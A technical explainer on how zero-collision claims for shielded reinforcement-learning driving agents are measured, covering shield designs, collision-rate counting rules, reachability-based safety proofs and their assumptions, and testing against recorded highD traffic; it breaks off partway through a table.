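# How zero-collision claims for shielded driving agents are measured

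## What a shield does and what a collision rate counts

A shielded driving agent combines a learned driver with a separate shield. The learned driver is a program trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from a numerical reward for progress and a penalty for crashing. The shield checks each action the learned driver proposes before the car carries it out, and blocks or replaces any action that fails the check. The penalty makes crashes rarer but does not rule them out, so researchers add the shield to prevent the rest. They then usually test the two together on a set of simulated drives and report the share that ended in a crash, and many report zero.

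*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) claims "collision-free behavior during both training and deployment" for such an agent in CARLA, a driving simulator. In ordinary traffic, no test drive ended in a collision during two-lane driving, multi-lane driving, merging or taking an exit. But the ego vehicle (the car the agent drives) could go no faster than 10 metres per second, and each drive stopped after 320 steps of 0.125 seconds, so no drive lasted more than 40 seconds or covered more than 400 metres. The simulator also gave the agent the exact position of every nearby vehicle, so the tests did not include camera or radar errors. When the researchers made neighbouring vehicles force their way into the ego vehicle's lane, the collision rate in multi-lane traffic rose from 0.00% to 13.4%.

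The zero-collision result is accurate for the tests that produced it. Its usefulness to anyone else depends on how the other vehicles behaved, which crashes the researchers counted, how long each drive lasted and whether the car reached its destination.

### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built shields from a safety rule written in formal logic and a simplified model of how the surroundings can change. Software uses both to work out in which states the agent can still avoid breaking the rule, whatever the surroundings do next. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent in those states, so it has to refuse some actions long before anything goes wrong. For example, a car heading for a cliff must slow down while the edge is still far away, because at the edge it is too late for any action to help.

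Their driving example was a toy car circling a block in a world of 480 by 480 pixels. At each step it moved 3 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The only safety rule was not to hit a wall, and there were no other vehicles. The shield's input was which side of the car, if any, had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The car never crashed with the shield, but without it the car was still crashing at the end of the experiment. The zero is real, but it was easy to achieve because walls, unlike other vehicles, do not move, and 60 pixels of warning leaves plenty of room to turn. A right-angle turn takes this car 12 steps and about 23 pixels of forward travel.

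The same paper describes two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield removes unsafe actions before the learned driver chooses, and gives it a list of those that remain. A post-posed shield checks the driver's choice, letting safe actions through and replacing unsafe ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) compares the two. Removing actions beforehand leaves the final decision with the learned driver, but is easy only if the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions. Correcting actions afterwards is generally easy to add to any driver, though it can slow learning, particularly if the driver gets the reward for an action it did not carry out.

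Yan and colleagues' shield relies on a safe distance, the gap at which a following car can still avoid a collision if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. At each step, the shield checks the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind, both in the ego vehicle's lane and in the next lane. The learned driver has four actions: speed up, keep its speed, slow down or change lane.

Suppose the vehicle ahead is too close, the next lane has no safe gap, and the vehicle behind has left enough room.

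1. The learned driver proposes a lane change. The shield looks the situation up in a table of permitted actions and rejects it.
2. A second network, which cannot choose a lane change, proposes speeding up. The shield rejects that too.
3. A third network, with both of those actions removed, proposes keeping the current speed. The table does not permit this either.
4. Slowing down is the only action left, and the car slows down.

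Sometimes every action the learned driver proposes fails the safety check, and a fallback controller takes over with a manoeuvre the designers fixed in advance. In driving, this is usually braking or following at a safe distance. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a fallback may be the only workable replacement for an unsafe action in fast and complicated situations, because computing the full set of safe actions takes too long. Designers differ on what the fallback should be. In Yan and colleagues' system, if all four gaps fail the check, the table permits only keeping the current speed. It labels that action safe, which seems doubtful when another vehicle is too close in front.

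A shield's planning horizon is how far ahead in time it checks, often a few seconds. The horizon has no fixed relation to the test length, which is how long one test drive lasts.

### The test loop

Each test begins with a scenario that specifies a road, starting positions and speeds, a goal, and a rule for how the other vehicles move. The simulator sets up the scenario and sends its state to the agent. The learned driver proposes an action, the shield passes or replaces it, and the simulator moves every vehicle forward by a fraction of a second and checks whether any overlap. This repeats until the ego vehicle reaches the goal, collides or runs out of time. Each run is called an episode, and a study typically includes a hundred or more.

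The rule for moving the other vehicles probably matters more than anything else in the set-up. In log replay, they repeat paths that real vehicles once drove, whatever the ego vehicle does. The paths are realistic but the vehicles cannot react. If the ego vehicle slows down where the human in the recording did not, the car behind simply drives into it. *CausalDrive* (2026) calls these "ghost" collisions and reports far fewer of them in its own simulator, where a trained model generates traffic that responds. (The comparison comes from the simulator's developers.)

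Scripted traffic does react, using fixed formulas for following and changing lanes. A common one is the intelligent driver model, which sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Vehicles using this formula are very good at avoiding collisions. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a pilot test in highway-env, a lightweight driving simulator, in which a lead vehicle braked in front of a follower running the formula's default settings. The follower never hit the lead vehicle, because the default settings keep such a large gap. The researchers had to vary the settings from timid to aggressive to get a realistic range of following distances. A shielded agent with this kind of vehicle behind it can brake sharply without being hit, so its clean record is partly due to the formula.

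Learned reactive traffic uses models trained on recorded driving, so the other vehicles respond to the agent and behave more like human drivers. But behaviour that was rare in the recordings may be missing from the test or may be modelled inaccurately.

### The fraction

A collision rate is a fraction:

collision rate = episodes with a counted collision ÷ episodes counted

Studies can choose how to define both the numerator and the denominator of a collision rate. The numerator can include every collision or only at-fault collisions, meaning those that the study's own rule attributes to the ego vehicle. One reason for the narrower count is that no driver can prevent every crash that somebody else causes. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers often weaken the safety requirement to "legal safety", under which unavoidable crashes caused by others are not the agent's failure. Some studies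 apply this by leaving out collisions in which another vehicle hits the ego vehicle from behind. But an agent that brakes abruptly may get hit from behind more often, and this count would leave out those collisions.

The first choice for the denominator is whether to count training runs or test runs. Yan and colleagues report the two separately, and the difference is sometimes large. With hostile traffic on a two-lane road, their agent had a collision-free rate of 100.0% in training and 92.9% in deployment.

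Researchers also have to choose what counts as one attempt. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) studies automated cars joining a platoon, a line of closely spaced automated vehicles. Its unit is the "event", which is one attempt to join. A training episode lasts 1,000 decision steps and can contain many attempts, so a rate per episode would differ from a rate per event. Without the shield, an attempt ended in success, failure or collision. Adding the shield created a new outcome, "abandonment", in which the car gave up on joining. With the shield, the collision rate was 0.0% in eleven of the twelve test conditions and 0.1% in the other, and between 2.8% and 8.3% of attempts were abandoned. Leaving abandoned attempts out of the denominator would overstate the success rate.

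Dividing collisions by distance can also change the size of a reported improvement. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) tests a method for reworking a learned planner's intended path before the car follows it. Over 220 routes, collisions fell 17%, from 117 to 97. Collisions per kilometre fell more, by 31%, from 8.19 to 5.62, because the car also drove further.

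An invented example shows how much these choices can change a result. Suppose a shielded agent drives 100 test runs. It reaches the goal in 84, runs out of time in 10 and collides in 6. In four of the collisions another vehicle hits it from behind, and in the other two it drives into someone else. Five of the 100 runs begin in a position where the shield can find no safe action. These are the two in which the agent drives into someone else and three in which it reaches the goal.

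| Counting rule | Counted collisions | Counted runs | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every collision, every run | 6 | 100 | 6.0% |
| Every collision, leaving out runs that timed out | 6 | 90 | 6.7% |
| At-fault collisions only, leaving out runs with no safe action at the start | 0 | 95 | 0% |

All three rates are correct. If the shield's guarantee covers only safe starting positions, a researcher could defend the last rate because the five excluded runs never tested that guarantee. But reporting the 0% in an abstract without the rule that produced it is a problem.

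### Four things "zero collisions" can mean

A zero-collision claim can be a theorem. In the general form given by Krasowski and colleagues, a system that starts in a state that has passed the safety check has a sequence of checked actions that keeps it safe until the end of the episode. The theorem covers every possible run and needs no test drives, but it holds only under its assumptions, chiefly that the model includes everything the real surroundings might do. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly, and that if the model treats a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the car enter it.

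A much weaker claim is that the agent has fewer collisions with the shield than without it. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the same learned driver with and without a shield in four highway-env environments, so any difference in collisions comes from the shield and not from different training. A lower collision rate is good evidence that the shield has an effect, but it doesn't show that the shielded driver is safe, because a very high rate can still be high after it is halved.

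Most published zeros mean that no counted collision was observed in a finite set of test runs. The true collision rate could still be above zero, and how far above depends on the number of runs and how much they differed from each other. *DualShield* (2026), a study of U-turns across oncoming traffic, reports 100 trials, but these cover only ten randomly generated configurations, each repeated ten times.

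Most readers will care about the claim that no collisions should be expected on real roads. Yan and colleagues do not make this claim, and they list real-world experiments as future work. The claim is also the hardest to support, because exposure on public roads has no time limit. Könighofer and colleagues observe that an event with a very low probability at every moment will happen eventually, given enough time. For shields that work with probabilities, they therefore often define safety over a fixed number of steps, which guarantees nothing about later steps.

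### Why the rate needs other figures beside it

A vehicle can avoid collisions by not moving, so a collision rate alone doesn't show whether it can complete a manoeuvre. In the U-turn study, three methods had no collisions but differed in how many turns they completed and how quickly. A standard controller that repeatedly optimises a short stretch of the path ahead completed none of the U-turns in 100 trials because it kept getting stuck. A second method completed 80% of the turns and took 7.39 seconds on average, while the study's own method completed all of them and took 4.7 seconds. These methods are planners that compute a path, not learned drivers, but collision rate has the same limitation for both.

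Learned drivers show the same pattern. In Yan and colleagues' exit task, a comparison system in which a rule-based expert overrides unsafe actions was collision-free in 97.8% of runs but took the exit in only 0.10%. Their own agent was collision-free in every run and succeeded in 80.2%, so it missed roughly one exit in five. A missed exit is a nuisance to a passenger, not an injury, but the rate of missed exits should be reported alongside the zero collision rate.

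Measuring collisions per kilometre helps with cars that barely move, but it does not remove the trade-off between safety and progress. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* reports that removing the part of its method that rewards progress cut collisions on 36 routes from 10 to 2, and the rate per kilometre from 3.18 to 0.79. The car was therefore safer over the distance it drove, but it completed about a third fewer routes, 15 instead of 22. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the car is for, so readers need both the collision rate and the number of completed routes to judge.

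Distance also affects how different two drivers appear. *Driving on Memory* (2026) plots the share of collision-free routes against distance travelled rather than time, so that slow driving isn't rewarded. The gap between the two learned drivers it compares generally widened with distance, so a test that stopped early would have made them look more alike.

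## Safety proofs and the conditions they depend on

A proven zero-collision claim for a shielded driving agent usually depends on the shield checking each plan while the car is moving. Pek, Koschi and Althoff explain in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that there are too many possible traffic situations to check them all beforehand. With ten other vehicles, five lanes and only 20 possible values for each measurement, there are already about 10^82.

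### How the proof works

Wang and Althoff (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, built a shield of this kind for highways. Every 0.4 seconds the learned driver proposes a path for the next two seconds, and the shield does the following:

1. It computes every position that each nearby vehicle could reach in those two seconds, given physical limits and traffic rules. This computation is set-based prediction.
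2. It works out where the ego vehicle could go without entering any of those positions.
3. It looks for the path closest to the proposed one that stays in this free space and ends in an "invariably safe" state, meaning one from which the car can go on avoiding collisions indefinitely.
4. If it finds no such path, the car continues along the last path that passed.

Pek and colleagues write the collision check as a condition on two sets of positions:

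O_ego(t) ∩ O_others(t) = ∅ for every time t from now to the end of the plan

O_ego(t) contains every position the ego vehicle might occupy at time t, allowing for small departures from the planned path. O_others(t) contains every position the other road users might occupy. If the two sets never overlap during the plan, no collision can happen in that time, whichever permitted manoeuvres the others choose.

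The safe end state extends the guarantee beyond the two seconds. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) add a full-braking manoeuvre to the end of each path they check. The car never carries out this manoeuvre, which is there only to confirm that the car could still brake safely from that point. Braking is not always the best option, so the city-driving shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets* (Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, 2022) can also accelerate out of the junction and then stop.

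Every accepted plan includes a safe way out, so at the next check the car either finds another acceptable plan or takes the way out it already has. A car that starts safe therefore stays safe for as long as the conditions hold.

This proof does not depend on the learned driver, so engineers can retrain or replace the driver without redoing the proof. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same kind of check to a large language model that makes driving decisions. Its guarantee also holds only for behaviour that fits the assumed traffic rules and models.

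Set-based prediction works best over short periods, because the predicted area grows quickly. Suppose another car is travelling at 30 m/s and can speed up or slow down by at most 8 m/s². After one second it could be anywhere in a stretch 8 metres long. After three seconds the stretch is 72 metres long, assuming no speed limit. Pek and colleagues warn that over a long planning horizon the predicted areas can block the whole road.

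### The conditions

The proof depends on at least five conditions:

- The car must start in a safe state. Wang and Althoff dropped 464 of their 2,816 recorded scenarios because the shield could not find a safe plan at the start. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff also left out scenarios with unsafe starts, along with those in which another vehicle appeared close by during the first planning cycle.
- No vehicle may accelerate or brake harder than the assumed limit. The city study sets this at 8 m/s² and the two highway studies at 11.5 m/s².
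- Other road users must keep the traffic rules that the prediction assumes.
- The shield must know where the other road users are. In the city study it received exact positions and speeds, nothing was hidden from view, and there were no pedestrians or cyclists.
- The shield's model of the ego vehicle must include everything the real car might do. Wang and Althoff use a simplified model for speed, and say that somebody should check it against recordings from the real vehicle.

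The condition about traffic rules also requires certain vehicles to keep a safe distance from the ego vehicle. Wang and Althoff's prediction starts with the positions a vehicle could physically reach and keeps only those it could reach without reversing, speeding excessively or using a forbidden lane. It then removes positions that certain vehicles could reach only by coming too close to the ego vehicle. These are some of the most dangerous positions, so it matters whether real drivers keep their distance. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff found that the human drivers in their highway recordings sometimes followed the vehicle ahead too closely.

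CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the prediction tool behind several of these shields, drops an assumption for an individual vehicle as soon as it detects a violation. The predicted area for that vehicle then grows, leaving the ego vehicle less room to drive in. This is only a partial remedy, because the shield can detect a violation only after it has begun, when the ego vehicle is already following a plan that relied on the broken rule.

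Hidden road users need a similar extension. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, also predict the movements of vehicles and people that might be out of sight. It is hard to decide how much to assume about them. *Don't double it* (2026) describes early methods that modelled an infinitely long vehicle emerging from behind an obstacle at maximum speed. A car that plans for this can get stuck in dense traffic or drive so unpredictably that it creates danger.

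Every assumed limit involves a trade-off. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff note that limits set too wide leave the car little room, but if they are too narrow, another vehicle may leave its predicted area, which is unsafe. In the city study, the shielded agent reached its goal in 25.3% to 29.9% of test runs, depending on the junction, compared with 44.4% to 75.0% for an agent without the safety checks. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to cautious parameters, which they say the guarantee requires.

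### What "does not cause a collision" means

These researchers prove legal safety, which does not rule out all collisions. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) define it to mean that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

The theorem still holds if another driver runs a red light and hits the car, because that driver broke one of its conditions. The proof also depends on any vehicle following in the car's current lane to keep its own distance, so Wang and Althoff's test for a safe end state includes the gap to a following vehicle only in a lane the car is moving into.

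Many collisions can fall outside the guarantee. When Wang and Althoff tested their shield with random actions on recorded traffic, 11.51% of scenarios ended in a collision that they attributed to other vehicles. These collisions do not contradict the theorem, so the right figure to compare with it is the rate of at-fault collisions.

The rule for deciding fault must match the conditions of the proof. A rule that excludes every rear-end collision does not match them, because some of these collisions happen when the ego vehicle pulls out too close in front of another vehicle, which the proof was supposed to rule out.

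### How one parameter can carry the guarantee

The safe distance shows how much depends on the numbers in the model. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff calculate it as follows:

d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²) ÷ (2 × a_max) + v_f × t_react

Here v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading cars, a_max is the maximum braking of both cars, and t_react is the follower's reaction time. The first part of the formula is the difference between the two braking distances, and the second is how far the follower travels before it starts to brake. The study sets t_react to 0.32 seconds and a_max to 11.5 m/s², which is based on common values for midsize cars such as the BMW 320i.

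The following example is an illustration and does not come from the study. Two cars are both travelling at 30 m/s, or 108 km/h. Because their speeds and maximum braking are equal, their braking distances cancel out and only the reaction time matters:

d_safe = 0 + 30 × 0.32 = 9.6 metres

Now suppose that the follower can brake at only 7 m/s², perhaps because its tyres are worn, while the leader can still brake at 11.5 m/s². The braking distances no longer cancel, so each car needs its own term:

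d_safe = 30² ÷ (2 × 7) − 30² ÷ (2 × 11.5) + 30 × 0.32 ≈ 64.3 − 39.1 + 9.6 = 34.8 metres

The required gap is more than three times as long. A shield that still used the original figure would accept a gap of 9.6 metres. If the leader then braked as hard as it could, the follower would hit it after about 1.7 seconds, at a relative speed of nearly 10 m/s. The shield would have worked as designed and the mathematics would be correct, but the proof would not apply to that car.

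*Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) starts from a formula for the required gap between two cars, with a separate braking limit for each. It then simplifies the formula by making the limits equal and setting the reaction time to zero. With those settings, two cars at the same speed need no gap. A theorem can be valid under these assumptions, although real cars always take some time to react.

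### How long a guarantee lasts

Proofs also differ in how far into the future they apply. Wang and Althoff list 29 earlier systems that use reinforcement learning for driving with some attention to safety, and give the type of guarantee for each. Counting their entries gives the following totals:

| Type of guarantee | What it rules out, if its conditions hold | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| For infinite time | A collision caused by the ego vehicle at any point | 4 |
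| For the planning horizon | A collision before the end of the current plan | 4 |
| For one time step | A collision during the next step | 2 |
| With a certain probability | Nothing completely, but it limits the risk | 3 |
| For an accurate or simplified vehicle model | A collision, if the real car behaves like the model | 2 |
| None | Nothing | 14 |

Nearly half of the systems have no safety guarantee. The four with a guarantee for infinite time all choose from a short list of actions, such as changing lanes or going straight. Wang and Althoff describe their method as the first to give an infinite-time guarantee to a learned driver that can choose any acceleration and steering within a range.

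A guarantee that covers only the planning horizon can leave a car unable to avoid a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 35 metres ahead, and its shield looks one second into the future. Holding that speed for one second covers 30 metres, so the plan passes. But the car needs about 39 metres to stop, even braking at 11.5 m/s², so it is already certain to crash if it has no room to swerve. The requirement for a safe end state exists to prevent this.

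A guarantee with a stated probability differs from a safety proof. Althoff and Magdici, in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, point out that probabilistic methods can estimate the chance of a collision but cannot prove that a manoeuvre is collision-free. If a car has a 99.9% chance of getting through each junction safely, and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 junctions.

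Researchers can disagree about which type of guarantee a system has. Wang's 2022 paper claims legal safety for an infinite time, but the table that Wang and Althoff published a year later lists the same system in the category for one time step. This is probably because the 2022 method solves its safety problem one step at a time and treats some quantities as constant during that step.

### What happened when the planning horizon grew

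Wang's 2022 shield uses a control barrier function, which here is the actual gap minus the safe distance. The shield limits the rate at which this margin can shrink to three times its current size per second. A 10-metre margin can shrink at up to 30 m/s, a 1-metre margin at up to 3 m/s, and a margin of zero cannot shrink.

Wang and Althoff tested this shield with planning horizons of 0.04, 0.4, 1.2, 2 and 4 seconds. They fed it random actions and counted a run as unsafe if the ego vehicle caused a collision or left the road. The share of unsafe runs rose as the horizon grew. With their own set-based method, the share was zero at every horizon.

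The cause was the barrier-function shield's prediction of other vehicles, which assumes that those ahead brake as hard as they can in their own lane. In the example that Wang and Althoff show, this assumption was good enough over 0.4 seconds, but over one second another vehicle changed lane and ended up outside the predicted area. Set-based prediction had included the lane change from the start. Sideways movement has no single worst case, so a shield has to consider the whole range of possible paths.

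This comparison warrants caution because Wang and Althoff were comparing the older shield with their own new method, and they had to extend the older one themselves to make it plan more than one step ahead. Its results at four seconds are therefore weak evidence about the original, which was meant to work in steps of 0.04 seconds. Wang designed both shields, so a misunderstanding of the older one is unlikely. The explanation is still convincing because it is based on a specific manoeuvre that one prediction covered and the other missed.

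### What a test adds to a proof

If a simulator keeps every other vehicle within the assumed limits, gives the shield exact positions, and moves the ego vehicle using the shield's own equations, the theorem already implies that the ego vehicle will not cause a collision. A thousand collision-free runs would mainly show that the programmers implemented the theorem correctly. More such runs might uncover a rare bug, but they couldn't show whether real drivers stay within the limits.

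The city study came close to this arrangement. It used only safe starting states, exact positions and unobstructed views, and it did not count collisions that other vehicles caused. The main difference was that the other vehicles followed recordings of real drivers, who could have broken the assumptions. Tests on recorded traffic therefore check a little more than the code, though they have other problems.

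The code is still worth checking, because a proof on paper cannot show that the software calculates correctly. A shield has to combine road maps, predicted areas and an optimisation problem several times a second, and a mistake in any of them could invalidate the guarantee. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a Technical University of Munich press release on the 2020 work by Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, Althoff says that simulations established that "the predictive calculations are correct".

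Tests can also show how much each part of a shield contributes. The city shield has one check for lanes and another for junctions. The agent caused collisions in 1.9% to 4.9% of test runs with only one check switched on, and in none with both.

Some conditions are easy to miss in a simulator, such as whether the shield runs fast enough. Wang and Althoff's shield took 473 milliseconds on average to check a plan, but the car was supposed to get a new plan every 400 milliseconds. The delay doesn't matter in a simulation that waits for each calculation to finish, but real traffic keeps moving. Wang and Althoff say that faster code could reduce the time, but zero collisions in their simulator don't show that the current shield could keep up on a road.

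### Testing the assumptions themselves

Researchers can test the assumptions without running the shielded agent by using conformance testing, which compares a model's predictions with measurements of the real system. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) requires the set of outcomes the model predicts to contain every outcome the real system can produce, at every time step and in every possible test case. This condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring a safety proof from the model to the real system, provided the proof computes its predictions at least as cautiously as the conformance test did.

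Nobody can measure every outcome a real car could produce, so researchers use recordings. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) defines a version of conformance for this purpose, in which the predicted set must contain every measurement in the available test cases. It also defines trace conformance, which is stricter because a single run of the model must reproduce the whole recorded sequence. The weaker version is enough for a shield that needs only the possible positions of another vehicle.

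For a driving shield, the test could involve taking a recorded car at one moment, predicting its possible positions for the next two seconds, and checking whether it stayed inside the predicted area at each step. Suppose the car was travelling at 30 m/s and the shield assumes that nobody brakes harder than 8 m/s². The car should then cover at least 44 metres in two seconds. If the driver braked at 11.5 m/s², the car covered only 37 metres, 7 metres short of the predicted area, and that one recording would be enough to show that the 8 m/s² limit is wrong.

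Krasowski, Wang and Althoff suggest a test of this kind for their physical limits and cite an earlier one of a pedestrian model. Wang and Althoff recommend one for their vehicle model. Neither study reports running its proposed test, so both guarantees still depend on limits that the researchers chose.

Passing such a test would make the assumptions more believable but would not prove them, because the test covers only the recorded cases. The choice of recordings matters as much as their number. Several hours of calm highway traffic may not contain a single emergency stop, so a braking limit that was much too low could pass.

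## Tests against recorded traffic

Between 2020 and 2023, several studies tested shielded agents in recordings of real traffic and reported no collisions. Drivers in such recordings may break the assumptions of a safety proof. Most of the studies excluded certain collisions, vehicles or starting positions, usually for sensible reasons, so their zero-collision results apply only to the cases that remained.

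### How a recording becomes a test

Three of the studies use highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes how the drone hovered beside the road at six sites around Cologne, filming about 420 metres of motorway at a time. Software found the vehicles in each frame and joined their positions into paths. The recordings cover 16.5 hours, 110,000 vehicles and about 45,000 kilometres of driving. Drivers can hardly see the drone, so they behave normally, and from above no vehicle blocks the view of another.

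Researchers turn a recording into a test as follows:

1. They delete one vehicle from the recording.
2. They put the ego vehicle where the deleted vehicle started.
3. They make the deleted vehicle's final position the goal.
4. The simulator replays the recorded path of every other vehicle.

In the 2020 lane-changing study by Krasowski and colleagues, the ego vehicle reached its goal by touching the area that the deleted vehicle occupied at the end of its path. The agent therefore had to get far enough along the road and be in the correct lane.

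The tests are short because the filmed road is only 420 metres long. A car travelling at 31 m/s crosses it in about 13.6 seconds, the median time a vehicle stays in view. The scenarios in the lane-changing study last about 12.5 seconds. Wang and Althoff's last 40 seconds, but a car would have to average only 10.5 m/s (38 km/h) to stay on the filmed road that long. The 40 seconds is therefore probably the duration of the recorded traffic, and most drives at motorway speed would be much shorter.

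The recordings are also fairly undemanding. Krajewski and colleagues filmed only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) searched highD for situations relevant to a regulation on automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h. It notes that most of the recorded traffic is faster than that. Recordings of traffic jams or roads with lower speed limits would have suited its purpose better.

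Lane changes are also rare, with 5,600 complete ones in the whole collection, or about one for every 20 vehicles. In the scenarios that Krasowski and colleagues used, human drivers changed lanes an average of 0.1 times per scenario, possibly because traffic was light. An agent could complete most of these tests by staying in its lane, so a zero-collision result from this lane-changing study comes mostly from drives that needed no lane change.

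### False collisions and hidden conflicts

Log replay causes two errors that work in opposite directions.

Replaying recorded traffic can produce false or "ghost" collisions, which a real driver would have avoided. Suppose the agent's car is travelling at 30 m/s with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. In the recording, both drivers held their speed. If the agent instead brakes gently, at 2 m/s², the replayed car keeps going and hits it after about 4.5 seconds. A human driver would have had that time to slow down.

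*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) uses this error to test whether simulated traffic reacts properly. It looks for ego paths that depart from the recording enough to cause a collision or near miss under log replay, but where the other vehicles could have prevented it by behaving reasonably. It then runs the simulated traffic against these paths.

The opposite error is a hidden conflict. Suppose the deleted driver signalled and moved left, and a driver in the left lane slowed to make room. In the replay, that car still slows at the same moment, even if the agent doesn't signal or is in a different position. The agent can then change lanes into the gap without a collision. On a real road the gap might never have appeared, and the same lane change could have caused a crash.

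The driver whom the agent replaces got through the recorded traffic without a collision, so every test has at least one collision-free path unless the recording contains errors. The replay becomes less realistic the further the agent departs from that driver's path.

Researchers can easily correct for false collisions, because they can inspect each one in the results and exclude it. Hidden conflicts are harder to correct for because they look like ordinary collision-free runs. Excluding only the false collisions lowers the reported collision rate, possibly below the rate in traffic that reacts to the agent.

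Log replay remains in use partly because it gives a fixed standard of comparison. *DriveMLP* (2026) trains a driver with a reward based on the recorded human path. If the other vehicles reacted to the agent, that path would no longer be a valid guide, because the human drove it in different traffic. This is a good reason to train with replay, but it doesn't make replay a realistic safety test.

Errors in the recordings can also produce collisions. Krajewski and colleagues warn that NGSIM, an older set of American recordings, contains collisions that never happened and physically impossible speeds. *Discrete Contrastive Learning for Diffusion Policies in Autonomous Driving* (2025) replaced NGSIM's recorded paths with scripted vehicles, partly to avoid crashes caused by errors such as stationary vehicles with non-zero speeds. Such errors should matter less in highD, where positions are accurate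 to about one pixel, or 10 centimetres of road.

### The zeros and their cost

Krasowski and colleagues trained agents on 80% of their scenarios and tested them on the other 20%. They used two kinds of neural network, only one of which had a memory of earlier moments, and trained each kind with and without the shield.

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, trained one agent without a shield and tested it on 2,000 scenarios, both with and without a shield. Their shield replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. The paper gives the source of the scenarios only as the CommonRoad database, a public collection of driving tasks, and includes no rule for leaving out collisions.

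| Study and agent | Collisions without shield | Collisions with shield | Goal reached without shield | Goal reached with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasowski and colleagues, network with memory | 1.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| Krasowski and colleagues, network without memory | 0.8% | 0.0% | 97.1% | 75.4% |
| Kochdumper and colleagues | 0.5% (10 runs) | 0% | 95.35% | 96.25% |

In the lane-changing study, the shielded agents ran out of time in 12.5% and 24.6% of tests, compared with 3.7% and 2.1% for the unshielded ones. The shielded agents' average speeds were almost identical to those of the human drivers, so they did not avoid collisions by driving slowly. The researchers say the shielded agent is more cautious than normal drivers, especially in dense traffic, where the predicted positions of other vehicles leave it little free road.

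Some of this drop in goals reached came from training with the shield rather than from the shield itself. When the researchers trained agents without a shield and added one only for the test, the agents caused no collisions and reached the goal in 87% of scenarios. For the network without memory, adding the shield afterwards worked better than training with it, which gave only 75.4%.

Kochdumper and colleagues found that the shield did not reduce how often their agent reached the goal. It did so in 1,925 scenarios with the shield and 1,907 without it. One likely reason is that their shield predicts only 0.8 seconds ahead, while the system in the lane-changing study plans up to 2.7 seconds ahead and then adds a braking manoeuvre. The predicted positions of other vehicles cover much less road after 0.8 seconds, so there is less need for the shield to intervene.

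The short horizon also limits the guarantee to those 0.8 seconds. The researchers note that extending it would require a fallback planner or plans that always end in a safe stop. Without either, the zero-collision result for whole drives is only an observation from 2,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, with 95% confidence.

### How often the shield had a collision to prevent

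A shield can prevent a collision only in scenarios where the agent would otherwise crash. In the test by Kochdumper and colleagues, the agent without the shield crashed in 10 of 2,000 scenarios. In one of them, it changed lanes too early and hit a truck beside it. With the shield, it waited, changed lanes just in time and reached its goal. Because the same agent faced the same scenarios both times, the fall from 10 collisions to 0 is good evidence that the shield works, although the agent avoided collisions without help in the other 1,990 scenarios.

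The lane-changing study probably had even fewer collisions to prevent. Its recordings total 5.1 hours, so a fifth of them is about one hour of driving. If the scenarios do not overlap, that makes roughly 290 tests, and collision rates of 0.8% and 1.3% would mean two to four collisions per agent. With so few collisions, the difference between 1.3% and 0.0% is weak evidence on its own.

Much stronger evidence comes from another experiment in the same study, in which Krasowski and colleagues tested the shield-trained agents with the shield switched off. These agents crashed in 23% of scenarios with the memory network and 27% without it, while agents that had never had a shield crashed in about 1%. The shield-trained agents also reached the goal less often.

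The researchers explain that the shield kept these agents out of dangerous situations during training, so the agents never received the heavy penalties for such situations and did not learn to handle them.

The learned driver was not safe by itself, so the 0.0% describes the driver and shield together. If the shield failed on the road, the car would be left with a worse driver than one trained without a shield. The 0.0% is also more impressive because the shield had to prevent a collision in about a quarter of the scenarios rather than one in a hundred.

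Those extra collisions happened because the ego vehicle drove badly in ordinary traffic, so preventing them shows that the shield can restrain a poor driver. The shield could still fail when another driver does something dangerous, and calm motorway recordings rarely include such behaviour. Reporting how often the same driver crashes without the shield would help readers see how many crashes the shield prevented, but they would also need to know what caused those crashes.

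### Leaving out unsafe starts

Before training their agent, Wang and Althoff ran their shield on all 2,816 scenarios with random actions instead of a learned driver. They wanted to make sure that every scenario used later was feasible, meaning that the shield could find a safe plan at the start. The approximate numbers of runs below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| How the run ended | Share of runs | Approximate number |
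|---|---|---|
| No safe plan at the start for speed and distance | 16.48% | 464 |
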